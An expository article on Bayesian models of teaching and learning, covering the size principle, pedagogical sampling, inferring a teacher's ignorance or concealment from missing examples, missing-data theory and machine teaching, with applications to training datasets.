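# How learners infer what their teachers do not know from the choice of examples

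## Why the choice of examples carries information

Learning from examples means working out a general rule from a limited number of cases. A child who has heard the word "dog" for three animals has to work out which other animals it covers, and a spam filter has to sort new e-mails after training on old ones. Often a person, team or program has picked the examples beforehand. Whoever picks them is the *teacher*, and whoever infers the rule is the *learner*. A learner who knows how the teacher picked the examples can conclude more from them than one who looks only at their content, because the examples the teacher left out are also evidence.

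Suppose a new employee asks which travel costs the company refunds, and a manager answers by showing three approved claims, all for train tickets. The employee will suspect that the company does not refund taxi fares. This suspicion is reasonable if the manager knows the policy and picked the claims to explain it, but much less so if the manager took the top three sheets from a pile. If the manager is also new and has only ever handled claims for train tickets, the absence of taxis may reflect what the manager knows rather than the policy.

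The people who train AI models also choose examples, often millions of them, and a model might draw similar conclusions about those people. The mathematics for such conclusions comes from research on how people learn concepts.

### Bayes' rule and three ways to choose examples

A learner begins with a set of *hypotheses*, the candidate answers to the question of what the rule is. Each has a *prior* probability, which is how strongly the learner believes it before seeing any examples. Each also has a *likelihood*, the probability that these particular examples would turn up if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two. The learner's belief in a hypothesis after seeing the examples is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. With h for a hypothesis and d for the data, that is

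P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ and makes the beliefs add up to 1.

The likelihood, or the chance of seeing a given example, depends on how the teacher picked it. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three ways of picking examples, and a team building a spam filter could use any of them.

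Under *weak sampling*, the team draws e-mails at random from the whole mail server and then labels each one as spam or not. If the server holds n e-mails, the likelihood of any labelled e-mail is 1/n under every hypothesis that agrees with its label and 0 under the others. The labels can rule hypotheses out, but the draw does not favour any of those that remain.

Under *strong sampling*, the team draws at random from a folder that contains only spam. The likelihood of an example is now 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of members the concept has under hypothesis h. For k independent draws, it is 1/|h|^k. A narrow concept has fewer members, so each one is more likely to be drawn.

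*Pedagogical sampling* requires a teacher who knows the concept and picks examples that will make the learner believe it. Here the team reads through the folder and picks the ten messages that would best show a newcomer what spam is. When the true concept is h, the teacher is more likely to choose a set of examples d the more strongly it would make the learner believe h: P(d | h) ∝ P(h | d)^α, where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α measures how hard the teacher tries.

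A learner's *sampling assumption* is its belief about how the examples were chosen, and it can be wrong. Ouyang and Frank (2017) point out in *Pedagogical learning* that most machine-learning methods assume independent random draws, even when people picked the training examples with care. A real training set may also mix all three sampling methods, for example by adding hand-picked demonstrations to a random crawl.

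### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a simple game to study how strong sampling affects a learner's beliefs. A computer program has a hidden rule about the whole numbers up to 100, such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45". The learner sees a few numbers that satisfy the rule and judges which others do.

Suppose the program produces 2, 16 and 4, an example from *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025). Two of the rules that fit are "powers of two", with 7 members up to 100 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and "even numbers", with 50. Under strong sampling, the likelihood of the three numbers is 1/7³ for powers of two and 1/50³ for even numbers, so the examples favour powers of two by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. The ratio was about 7 to 1 after the first number and 51 to 1 after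 the second, and a fourth power of two would raise it to about 2,600 to 1. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller hypotheses the *size principle*, and it grows exponentially with the number of examples. Under weak sampling, both rules agree with all three labels, so the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many such examples follow.

The 364 comes from the absence of even numbers that are not powers of two. A program drawing at random from the even numbers should soon have produced one, such as 10 or 38. Its chance of producing three powers of two in a row is (6/50)³, or about 1 in 580. Padmanabhan and colleagues call such a run a "suspicious coincidence".

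The learner estimates how likely a new number is to fit the rule by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. If these two rules were the only candidates and started out equally likely, a learner who assumes strong sampling would give 12 a probability of about 0.3%, while one who assumes weak sampling would give it 50%. Both learners would be certain that 8 fits, because both rules contain it.

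The result depends on how the examples are drawn and on the learner's prior. The formula assumes independent draws with repeats allowed; if the program never repeats a number, the ratio rises to 560. A learner who initially thought even numbers ten times as plausible as powers of two would end at odds of 36 to 1 in favor of powers of two. The prior must also give low probability to hypotheses that nobody would take seriously. The rule "2, 4, 16 and nothing else" covers only three numbers, so its likelihood is nearly 13 times that of powers of two. A learner who considered only the size of each hypothesis would always conclude that the concept consists of the examples and nothing more.

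People's judgements follow this pattern fairly well. Tenenbaum showed eight subjects either one or four random examples of a concept and asked them to rate how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to it. After 16 alone, the ratings were spread out, with somewhat higher values for numbers close to 16 or mathematically related to it. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the subjects rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, the ratings fell off with distance from the examples. The full Bayesian model accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%. As expected, it failed on the trials with four examples, because it could not reproduce how the ratings narrowed when subjects saw more examples.

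Later evidence is less tidy. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, collected 272,700 yes-or-no judgements. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared them with several models on a scale where 0 means identical responses and 1 means completely different ones. Their standard model, with the size principle, scored 0.36. The same model without it came slightly closer to people, at 0.33. Giving more prior weight to mathematical rules while keeping the size principle brought the score down to 0.30, so the comparison does not show that people ignore size. But it is a reason not to expect ratios like 364 to 1 in anybody's head. (Language models that Padmanabhan and colleagues questioned without further help showed no strong sign of the effect at all.)

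### When teacher and learner reason about each other

Under strong sampling, examples are still chosen at random. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) compares two sets of examples for "even numbers": 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. A random draw that allows repeats is equally likely to produce either set. No sensible teacher would use 2, 2, 2, because the learner would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". Good teaching examples have to fit the right hypothesis and also fit the wrong ones badly.

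Shafto and colleagues describe this with two equations.

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

The first equation describes the teacher, who picks data with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the correct hypothesis, raised to the power α. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the hypothesis. At α = 1 a set of examples that produces twice the belief is twice as likely to be picked, and as α approaches infinity the teacher always picks the set that produces the strongest belief. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher behaves this way. Each equation depends on the other's result, so one solves them by starting with a simple guess about the teacher and alternating between them until the values stop changing.

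Suppose a teacher has three cards, numbered 10, 15 and 7, and may show a learner one that satisfies a rule. The rule is "multiples of 10", "multiples of 5" or "any whole number", and the learner considers the three equally likely. Card 10 fits all three rules, card 15 fits the last two, and card 7 fits only "any whole number".

A teacher who picks at random among the cards that fit the rule shows card 10 with probability 1 if the rule is multiples of 10, 1/2 if it is multiples of 5, and 1/3 if it is any whole number. Dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives the learner's beliefs after seeing card 10, which are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If the card is 15 instead, the learner believes the rule is multiples of 5 with probability 0.60 and any whole number with probability 0.40. If it is 7, the learner is certain that the rule is any whole number.

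The teacher now chooses cards in proportion to these beliefs (α = 1). To teach multiples of 5, card 10 would produce a belief of 0.27 and card 15 a belief of 0.60, so the teacher shows card 10 with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.60) = 0.31 and card 15 with probability 0.69. To teach any whole number, the same calculation gives 0.11 for card 10, 0.25 for card 15 and 0.63 for card 7. To teach multiples of 10, the teacher has only card 10. The learner knows how the teacher chooses, so on seeing card 10 the learner compares its probabilities under multiples of 10, multiples of 5 and any whole number, which are 1, 0.31 and 0.11. Dividing each by their sum gives new beliefs of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08. Repeating the calculation for both teacher and learner further strengthens the learner's belief in multiples of 10.

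| How the learner thinks the teacher picked card 10 | Multiples of 10 | Multiples of 5 | Any whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all three cards, then labelled it (weak) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| At random from the cards that fit (strong) | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| To help the learner, one round | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| To help the learner, two rounds | 78% | 18% | 5% |

The learner's belief in "any whole number" drops from 33% to 5%, even though the card shown is the same in every row, because a helpful teacher with that rule in mind would probably have shown card 7. Further rounds slowly turn the cards into a code with one card for each rule. A larger α speeds this up. At α = 4, the teacher of multiples of 5 shows card 15 with probability 0.96 in the first round instead of 0.69.

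The procedure can be laid out in a spreadsheet with a row for each example and a column for each hypothesis. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) run it this way in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. The learner's step divides every row by its sum, and the teacher's step raises the entries to the power α and divides every column by its sum. The equations usually have more than one solution, and the starting guess determines which one the procedure reaches, so a teacher and a learner who start from different guesses may end up with different codes. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when the teacher can also show negative examples, and from strong sampling when the teacher cannot.

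The sharper conclusions are also further from the truth when the sampling assumption is false. Suppose the rule is "any whole number" and card 10 came up by chance. A learner who assumes weak sampling still gives the true rule a probability of 33%, while the learner in the bottom row gives it 5%.

Ouyang and Frank tested whether a single round of this reasoning helps a computer. They asked 40 people online to teach four text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by writing strings that did or did not match. They gave these examples to two programs, one that assumed weak sampling and one that assumed a helpful teacher. In one of the more favourable settings, accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.8. There was no gain at α = 1, which suggests that people teach more purposefully than that value implies. The test was easy because the programs had to choose between the right pattern and only two wrong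 ones. Each further round adds computation, because every step of the teacher's reasoning includes running the learner's reasoning.

### The rectangle game and other tests with people

Shafto and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people teach and learn in this way. The first was the rectangle game, with 73 students. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points, which the computer labels as inside or outside. A learner sees the labelled points and draws the rectangle. Learning from random points is slow. To be certain of the rectangle, a learner needs six particular points, four just outside the edges and two in opposite corners. A helpful teacher can do nearly as well with just the two corner points if the teacher and learner both understand that inside points mark corners.

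The 18 students who taught did what the model predicts. After correcting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle fell in its corners, and 97% of the points they placed outside fell in the band closest to the edge. The experimenters told 44 learners, including the 18 who had taught, that a teacher had picked the points. When both points lay inside, these learners drew rectangles with the points near the corners. A comparison group of 29 picked two points themselves and learned whether each was inside. Their rectangles showed no such pattern.

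The results were weaker when one point lay inside and one outside. Only the students who had already taught put the inside point in a corner, while those who had not taught did the opposite. One weakness of the design is that the comparison group saw different points from the others, so the groups differed in their data as well as their beliefs about it.

The second experiment separates the two. It used 27 drawn lines, called "widgets", which were 8 to 22 millimetres long and mostly of middling length. First, 28 people each picked three lines to teach somebody else what lengths widgets have. Nearly half of them picked one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts, whereas random draws would mostly give three medium lines.

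Then 84 other people each saw three lines and rated how likely nine new lines were to be widgets. Half saw lines that a teacher had picked, and half saw randomly drawn lines. The experimenters told half of each group that a teacher had picked the lines and the other half that the lines were a random sample. So about half of the learners held a false belief about their examples.

| Where the three lines came from | What the experimenters told the learner | How widely the learner generalised |
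|---|---|---|
| A teacher | Random sample | Most widely |
| Random draw | Random sample | Second |
| A teacher | A teacher picked them | Third |
| Random draw | A teacher picked them | Most narrowly |

The two misinformed groups inferred the broadest and narrowest categories, as the model predicts. A teacher's short and long lines mark the limits of the category, but a learner who thinks they were drawn at random takes them for ordinary members and expects still shorter and longer ones. Randomly drawn lines tend to lie close together, so a learner who thinks a teacher picked them takes the shortest and longest for the limits and rejects normal widgets. The statistical tests support separate effects of what learners were told about the source and of the actual source, but not every individual step in the ranking. This is the most useful of the three experiments for anyone who assembles a training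 set, because good examples with a false account of their origin misled learners in a predictable direction.

The third experiment, with 86 students, was about cause and effect. A system has three parts that can be on or off, and a teacher has two turns to switch on a part and show how the parts are connected. In a *common cause*, part A turns on both B and C. In a *chain*, A turns on B and B turns on C. If the teacher switches on A both times and everything lights up, the system could have either structure. But a teacher who wanted to explain a chain would have switched on B the second time, so the choice to repeat A suggests a common cause.

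The teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.97. In the ambiguous cases, learners who believed that a teacher had done the switching leaned towards the common cause more than learners who believed that somebody was just experimenting. In a harder set of cases, where a part unexpectedly failed to respond or responded without an obvious reason, only the students who had taught first drew the predicted conclusions. Teaching seems to help people interpret another teacher's choices. Shafto and colleagues suggest that those students remembered which examples they had used themselves and did not have to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch.

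In a more recent test of the model, Ham and colleagues asked 151 people to teach short bead patterns by making a single necklace that contained them, and asked 295 others to recover the patterns. Learners did better with necklaces from the pedagogical model than with random ones that contained the right patterns, but they did best with necklaces that people had made. The human teachers seem to have relied on something missing from the model, probably that learners read a necklace from left to right. A version of the model that included this habit matched the teachers' choices best. A learner who uses the original model to interpret a human teacher's examples will therefore misread some of the choices.

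### What the model assumes about the teacher

Teachers also choose what to teach, and learners have expectations about that choice. In *Prior expectations in pedagogical situations*, Shafto, Goodman and colleagues (2010) asked 24 students to compare pairs of people who described which animals have a certain enzyme. The students slightly preferred the person with the more general fact when the pair were teachers (by 0.66 on a scale from −10 to 10), and the person with the more specific fact when the pair were just talking (by 0.56). A teaching situation can therefore change the prior as well as the likelihood, although the change in this study was small.

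The likelihood rests on a stronger assumption, that the teacher knows the right answer and wants the learner to reach it. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, by Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, applies this assumption to an adult showing a child one function of a new toy. If the toy had two functions, a knowledgeable and helpful adult would have shown both, so the child can conclude that there is probably only one. Preschoolers in the experiment did explore less after such a demonstration. The conclusion does not follow when an apparent accident reveals the same function, because nobody was trying to show everything the toy does.

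The model can relax the assumption that the teacher is trying to help. A teacher who makes no effort to help has an α of 0, and Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate α from the examples. But the model has no parameter for how much the teacher knows. In the card game, a learner who sees card 10 counts the absence of card 7 as evidence against "any whole number". That inference is sound only if the teacher knows that 7 satisfies that rule. A teacher who wants to help but has only ever seen multiples of 10 would show card 10 under any of the three rules. If the learner cannot tell which kind of teacher chose the card, the absence of 7 is evidence about what the teacher knows as well as about the rule.

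## Calculating what a missing example says about the teacher

A learner who is unsure whether the teacher knows the rule has to infer both the rule and the teacher's knowledge of it from the same examples. The learner can use Bayes' theorem to do both at once if each hypothesis combines a rule with a kind of teacher.

In the earlier card game, the teacher showed card 10 and not 15 or 7. Suppose the learner starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the teacher knows the rule and uses one round of reasoning to pick a helpful card, and a 20% chance that the teacher has only ever seen multiples of 10 and would show card 10 under any rule. After seeing card 10, the learner believes the following (some totals are off by a point because of rounding).

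| | Multiples of 10 | Multiples of 5 | Any whole number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher knows the rule | 46% | 14% | 5% | 66% |
| Teacher has seen only multiples of 10 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 34% |
| Total | 57% | 26% | 17% | 100% |

The learner's trust in the teacher falls from 80% to 66%. The learner is also less sure of the rule than a learner with complete trust would be, and gives "any whole number" a probability of 17% instead of 8%.

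Suppose the learner finds out from somebody else what the rule is. If it is "any whole number", only that column of the table still matters, and the chance that the teacher knows the rule drops to 31%. If it is "multiples of 10", the chance goes back up to 80%, because a knowledgeable teacher would have shown card 10 too. Learners can therefore use a missing example to judge the teacher if they already know the subject, or to learn about the subject if they already trust the teacher.

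### When silence is evidence

For a topic that the learner knows to exist, the calculation is short. The odds that the teacher knows the topic change by this factor:

P(gap | teacher knows) / P(gap | teacher does not know)

If a teacher who does not know the topic never shows the example, the bottom of the fraction is 1, so the fraction equals the probability that a knowledgeable teacher would leave the example out. A missing example is therefore evidence of ignorance only to the extent that a knowledgeable teacher would have been likely to show it.

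Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, apply the same condition to letters of reference. James wants to study mathematics, and his referee writes only that he is punctual and tries to look smart. The omission counts against him if the referee would be more likely to say nothing about maths ability for a bad mathematician than for a good one. That is plausible if the referee is his maths teacher. A tutor who meets James once a term would probably not mention maths in either case, so the tutor's omission is little evidence against him.

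They tested this on 95 students, who rated whether a university should accept James. The faint praise lowered the ratings when it came from the maths teacher and had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, although the difference between the two referees was significant only in a one-tailed test. The same faint praise raised the ratings when it followed a paragraph about how clever James was, since nothing important was then missing. The students knew what kind of referee was writing and were judging James. A reader who already knew that James was brilliant would have to explain the omission by something about the referee.

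A source's silence is informative when the source has what Sanford Goldberg calls *epistemic coverage*. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* takes up this notion and defines it roughly as follows: a source covers a subject if, for most claims about the subject, someone who relies on the source has evidence for the claim exactly when it is true. A railway timetable covers a train's stops, so a passenger who does not find Oxford on it can conclude that the train does not stop there.

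Few teachers show everything, and people allow for that. In *That'll Teach 'em*, Bass, Shafto and Bonawitz showed 150 adults videos of teachers who demonstrated all of a toy's functions, one of them, or none. The adults then imagined that one of these teachers had a new toy and showed them a single function. They guessed that the toy had 1.9 functions on average if the teacher usually showed everything, 4.2 if the teacher usually showed one thing, and 5.7 if the teacher usually showed nothing.

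### One hundred examples without the topic

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on 100 answered questions that its support team picked, and none of them is about customs duties. If a learner was 80% sure that the team understands customs duties before seeing these questions, how sure should it be now?

Let θ be the chance that any one example would be about customs duties if the team understands them, and suppose that a team without this knowledge never includes the topic. If the examples are independent, a knowledgeable team leaves the topic out of all 100 with probability (1 − θ)^100, and Bayes' rule gives

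P(knows | gap) = 0.8 (1 − θ)^100 / [0.8 (1 − θ)^100 + 0.2]

| Share of examples a knowledgeable team would spend on the topic (θ) | Chance of the gap if the team knows the topic | Belief that the team knows it | Examples needed to push the belief below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 82% | 0.77 | 693 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.35 | 69 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.02 | 28 |

The same gap can barely change the learner's belief or reduce it to almost nothing, depending on a rate that the dataset doesn't contain. Anyone judging what a gap reveals has to estimate that rate first, for instance from how often comparable teams cover the topic. The result also depends on the starting belief. At a rate of 2%, a learner who began at 0.95 would end at 0.72, and one who began at 0.5 would end at 0.12.

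The assumption that an ignorant team never includes customs examples is often wrong, because people can copy examples they do not understand. If an ignorant team would include customs duties in 1% of its examples and a knowledgeable team in 2%, finding none leaves the belief that the team is knowledgeable at 0.59 instead of 0.35. Copying also means that one customs example does not prove knowledge. If the rates are 1% and 5%, a knowledgeable team should produce about five customs examples in 100, and finding only one lowers the belief from 0.8 to 0.25.

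### When the learner has to guess the rate

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows θ. In *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, Zhao (2026) works out what happens when the learner does not. The theory is about how children learning a language decide which of the word combinations they never hear are mistakes and which just have not come up. In Zhao's model, a speaker produces a combination only if the grammar permits it, the occasion calls for its meaning, and the speaker prefers it to other wordings. Applying the model to teachers means replacing grammatical permission with the teacher's knowledge, an extension that Zhao's data do not test.

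If the rate θ is known, each omission multiplies the odds by 1 − θ, so the evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows linearly with the number of omissions. If the rate is uncertain but constant, the evidence grows much more slowly. Zhao models the learner's uncertainty about the rate with a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions. The evidence after n omissions is then about a × log n plus a constant, where a is smaller if the learner finds rates near zero more plausible.

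The difference is large in the customs case. The table compares a learner who knows the rate is 2% with one who is unsure of the rate but expects it to be 2% on average (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49).

| Examples, none on the topic | Belief that the team knows it, rate known | Belief that the team knows it, rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | Below 0.00000001 | 0.16 |
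| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.02 |

The uncertain learner can also explain a long silence by supposing that the team knows the topic but hardly ever uses it. After 100 omissions, this learner expects a knowledgeable team to use customs duties in 0.7% of its examples, not 2%, so the next omission is less surprising. The evidence grows slowly only if rates close to zero are possible. If the learner is certain that a knowledgeable team would include the topic in at least 1% of its examples, the evidence again grows at least linearly.

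Omissions are also stronger evidence when they come from many settings instead of one. Zhao calculates the probability of 16 omissions in a row for a permitted expression that speakers use 20% of the time on average. It is 0.234 if all 16 come from one context with its own unknown rate, and 0.028 if they come from 16 independent contexts. The first probability is higher because a single unusual context can explain the whole run. The difference shrinks, to 0.379 against 0.200 in Zhao's example, when all the contexts share an average that is itself uncertain. For a dataset, this suggests that we can learn less about a team from 100 examples produced in one afternoon than from 100 produced across many separate projects, unless the team has the same habits in all of them.

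Learners can narrow down the rate by looking at related cases. In another of Zhao's examples, a learner starts out 80% sure that an expression is permitted, checks on 12 occasions whether speakers use similar expressions, and then sees the expression omitted 16 times. If speakers never used the similar expressions, the learner is still 69.5% sure after the omissions. If they used them three times, the figure falls to 26.5%, and if six times, to 4.0%. Similarly, if a support team often covered import licences and shipping rules, its failure to mention customs duties would be more suspicious.

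The learner can therefore end up with more doubt about the expression that first seemed more likely to be permitted. For example, a learner might believe that one expression is permitted with probability 0.90 and expect it on 30% of occasions, and believe that another is permitted with probability 0.60 and expect it on 4%. After six omissions of each, these probabilities fall to 0.51 and 0.54. For teachers, the most informative omissions are of topics that the teacher almost certainly should know and would normally mention very often.

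Zhao's evidence that rates vary between settings comes from recordings of 11 English-speaking families. Adults never used articles such as "a" and "the" in 195 of 805 combinations of a noun, its grammatical role and a family, compared with about 170 expected if every family used them at the same rate. This supports treating the rate as uncertain when the learner is a child listening to adults, but the recordings don't measure how much it varies between people who write training examples.

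### Other reasons for a gap

A knowledgeable team can have good reasons to leave customs duties out.

| Reason | In the customs case | What would help to tell it from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| No occasion | No customer asked about customs | A record of all the questions the team could choose from |
| Cost | A correct answer takes hours to check | Whether the team also skipped slow topics that it certainly understands |
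| Irrelevance | The company ships only within one country | What users of the finished model actually ask |
| The learner already knows | The model handled customs questions well before training | Test results from before training, and whether the team skipped other topics the model had mastered |
| Deliberate concealment | Lawyers told the team to avoid the topic | Instructions to the team, or customs questions that somebody removed from an earlier version |

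Somebody who can talk to the team can run a simpler test by asking it ten questions about customs duties. A learner who has only the finished dataset cannot do that, and usually has few of the records in the last column either. Even a fully informed teacher with no reason to avoid a topic may leave it out because a short, well-chosen set of examples is enough.

Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, put value and cost into a formula for how a teacher chooses what to demonstrate:

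P(d | f, α) ∝ exp(α U(d) − C(d))

Here f stands for what the teacher knows, d for the demonstrations, U for their value to the learner, C for their cost and α for how much the teacher cares about that value. A good teacher with little time may leave out all but the most valuable items. In one experiment, 1,024 adults rated a teacher who had discovered some or all of a gadget's four functions. They rated a teacher who showed two functions higher if he knew only those two than if he knew all four. With two parameters fitted to the data, the model accounted for 96% of the variance in the average ratings of the 15 conditions. But the adults learned from cartoons exactly what the teacher knew, whereas a learner who notices a missing example has to infer it.

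Rival explanations can keep the learner's belief from falling below a certain level. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a knowledgeable team has some reason to avoid customs duties completely, and that otherwise it would spend 5% of its examples on them. After 100 examples without the topic, the learner's belief that the team knows it is 0.55, compared with 0.02 in the original calculation. The belief stays at about 0.55 even after a million more examples, because a team that deliberately avoids the topic and a team that does not know it produce identical data, and only a different kind of evidence can distinguish them.

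Zhao shows this most clearly for occasion and preference. Let q be the probability that an occasion calls for a certain meaning, and r the probability that the speaker then chooses the expression in question. No matter how large the sample, counting how often the expression appears can reveal only the product qr. For example, the rate is 21% whether the expression is called for 35% of the time and chosen on 60% of those occasions, or called for 70% of the time and chosen on 30% of them. Recording when the occasion arose as well makes it possible to estimate q and r separately. In Zhao's simulations with 512 recorded occasions, the average error was 0.017 for q and 0.029 for r.

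For the support team, this record is a log of the questions it could have picked. Suppose 10% of customers' questions are about customs duties and a knowledgeable team would pick one in five of those, which gives the rate of 2% from before. Without the log, the belief that the team is knowledgeable is 0.35 after 100 questions. If the log shows that none of the 100 was about customs duties, the belief goes back to 0.80, because the team had nothing to skip. If it shows ten such questions, all skipped, the belief is 0.30, and with 30 it is below 0.01. A log of rejected candidates is therefore one of the most useful records for judging a dataset's gaps, and it can raise or lower the belief that a team is knowledgeable.

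### Data missing at random

Statisticians have a related problem with incomplete tables. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore why some values are missing. Data are *missing at random* if, given the visible values, the chance of the observed pattern of blanks does not depend on the missing ones. Otherwise, they are *missing not at random*.

Suppose the support team has 1,000 answers to grade and leaves 200 blank. If it skipped every answer longer than 500 words, the missing grades are missing at random, because the skipping depends only on length, which anybody can see. If it skipped the answers it would have graded as bad, the grades are missing not at random, and the average of the remaining grades will be too high.

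For Bayesian inference, Rubin adds that the parameters that govern which values are blank must be "distinct" from the ones the analyst wants to estimate. Roughly, learning about one must not change what the analyst believes about the other. A learner who is curious about the team differs from the ordinary analyst by wanting to estimate the team's habit of leaving things out. With the 200 long answers, an analyst who takes length into account can study the quality of the answers without asking why the grades are missing. But even though the grades are missing at random, the blanks are excellent evidence that the team does not grade long answers.

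Rubin's distinction also requires a table with visible blanks. A set of 100 chosen questions has such blanks only if somebody keeps a list of the questions the team passed over.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that some authors apply this condition only to the pattern of blanks that occurred, and others to every pattern that could have occurred. They also note that the label "missing completely at random", for blanks unrelated to any of the data, is not in Rubin's 1976 paper. Knapp (2019) argues in *Almost All Missing Data Are MNAR* (missing not at random) that hardly any real data meet even the milder condition, missing at random. For examples that people chose by hand, missing not at random is the safer assumption.

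### Ignorance or bad intentions

Concealment is the hardest of the rival explanations to deal with, because a teacher who wants to mislead may try to look ignorant. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in children, who have to decide whom to believe. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a child who hears somebody name an object and infers three things together: the correct name s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k), and whether the informant is helpful (h). With ℓ for the name that the informant gives, Bayes' rule becomes

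P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

The informant's own belief, b, links knowledge to speech. The child cannot see it and has to add up the possibilities:

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ P(ℓ | b, h) P(b | k, s)

where the sum runs over everything the informant might believe. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct name, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant tries to pass that belief on, and an unhelpful one tries to prevent the child from sharing it.

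*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) presents a simplified model in which helpful informants always give the name they believe and unhelpful ones always give another. If there are four possible names, the child might start with a belief of 0.6 that the informant is knowledgeable and the same belief that the informant is helpful. If the informant then calls a ball a shoe, the child's belief in their knowledge falls to 0.44 and in their helpfulness to 0.33. If the informant correctly says "ball", the beliefs rise to 0.78 and 0.91. One wrong name makes the child doubt both qualities, since either ignorance or ill will could explain it. To tell which, the child needs to know something else about the informant, such as that they have just looked at the answer.

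In one experiment that the 2012 model covers, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds who had heard that the puppet was "a big liar" chose the other cup about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds went on trusting it. Across four studies, the model's predictions correlated with four-year-olds' choices at 0.82 when its starting belief in both knowledge and helpfulness was 0.6. To fit the three-year-olds, Shafto and colleagues had to raise the starting belief in helpfulness to 0.9 and make it harder to change. They concede that the younger children may not have known what "liar" means.

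Eaves and Shafto later applied the model to studies of people from eight months old to adulthood. Reasoning about intentions changed clearly with age, but reasoning about knowledge hardly changed. *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026) complicates these findings. Adults in that study considered both informants' past accuracy and whether their confidence matched their knowledge, whereas four-year-olds seemed to consider only past accuracy.

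These models need two changes before they can account for missing examples. They treat an informant as either knowledgeable on every topic or on none, but a support team may understand refunds and not customs duties. They also assume that the informant always gives an answer, right or wrong, which suits labelling errors better than omissions.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, add the option of saying nothing. In their model, a source who wants people to believe something false will lie if accuracy does not matter much and keep quiet if it does. A source without expertise may keep quiet because they have nothing to report. In the experiment, 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question on whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Readers took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed, more strongly when the politician was the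 finance minister than when the politician was a junior member of parliament who probably had not seen the figures. The inference was also stronger when the question was asked in parliament, where lying was illegal, than in the street. The model accounted for 98% of the variance in the average answers to the eight versions of the story, though averages are easier to predict than individual answers.

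A gap in a training set suggests concealment rather than ignorance when the team clearly knows the subject, has a motive to keep the learner from reaching some conclusion, and cannot write false examples.

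## What a fully informed teacher would leave out

A missing example suggests that a teacher doesn't know something only if a knowledgeable teacher would probably have included it. For simple learners, we can calculate what such a teacher would include. Researchers in *machine teaching* do this by reversing the usual machine learning problem. They start with the rule and look for the smallest dataset that will lead the learner to it.

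A teacher who already knows a rule still needs examples to teach it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the case of a geologist who can sort rocks but cannot copy that skill into a student's head, and so has to pick rocks that convey it. Someone who trains a spam filter to let spam through by sending it specially written e-mails is also a teacher in this sense.

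Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

minimise over D: ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² + η |D|

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here D is the dataset, θ\* is the target model and θ̂ is the model that the learner ends up with. The second line is ordinary training, in which the learner minimises the sum of ℓ, which measures how badly a model fits each example (x, y), plus a penalty of strength λ on large parameters. In the first line, the teacher chooses D to bring θ̂ close to θ\*, with a penalty of η for each example. To compare two datasets, the teacher has to work out what the learner would infer from each, which requires knowing the learning algorithm as well as the rule. The teacher can also limit the number of examples and minimise the error, or fix an acceptable error and minimise the number of examples. Each version could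 use another measure in place of the number of examples, such as the hours that a support team spends checking answers.

### How few examples are enough

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers below the cut-off are labelled negative and the rest positive. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of finding it to within 0.001. A learner who gets random labelled numbers needs about 1,000 of them, because n random numbers lie about 1/n apart. A learner who can ask for the label of any number needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a negative one just below it and a positive one just above it, no more than 0.001 apart. For more precision, the teacher only has to move these two numbers closer together.

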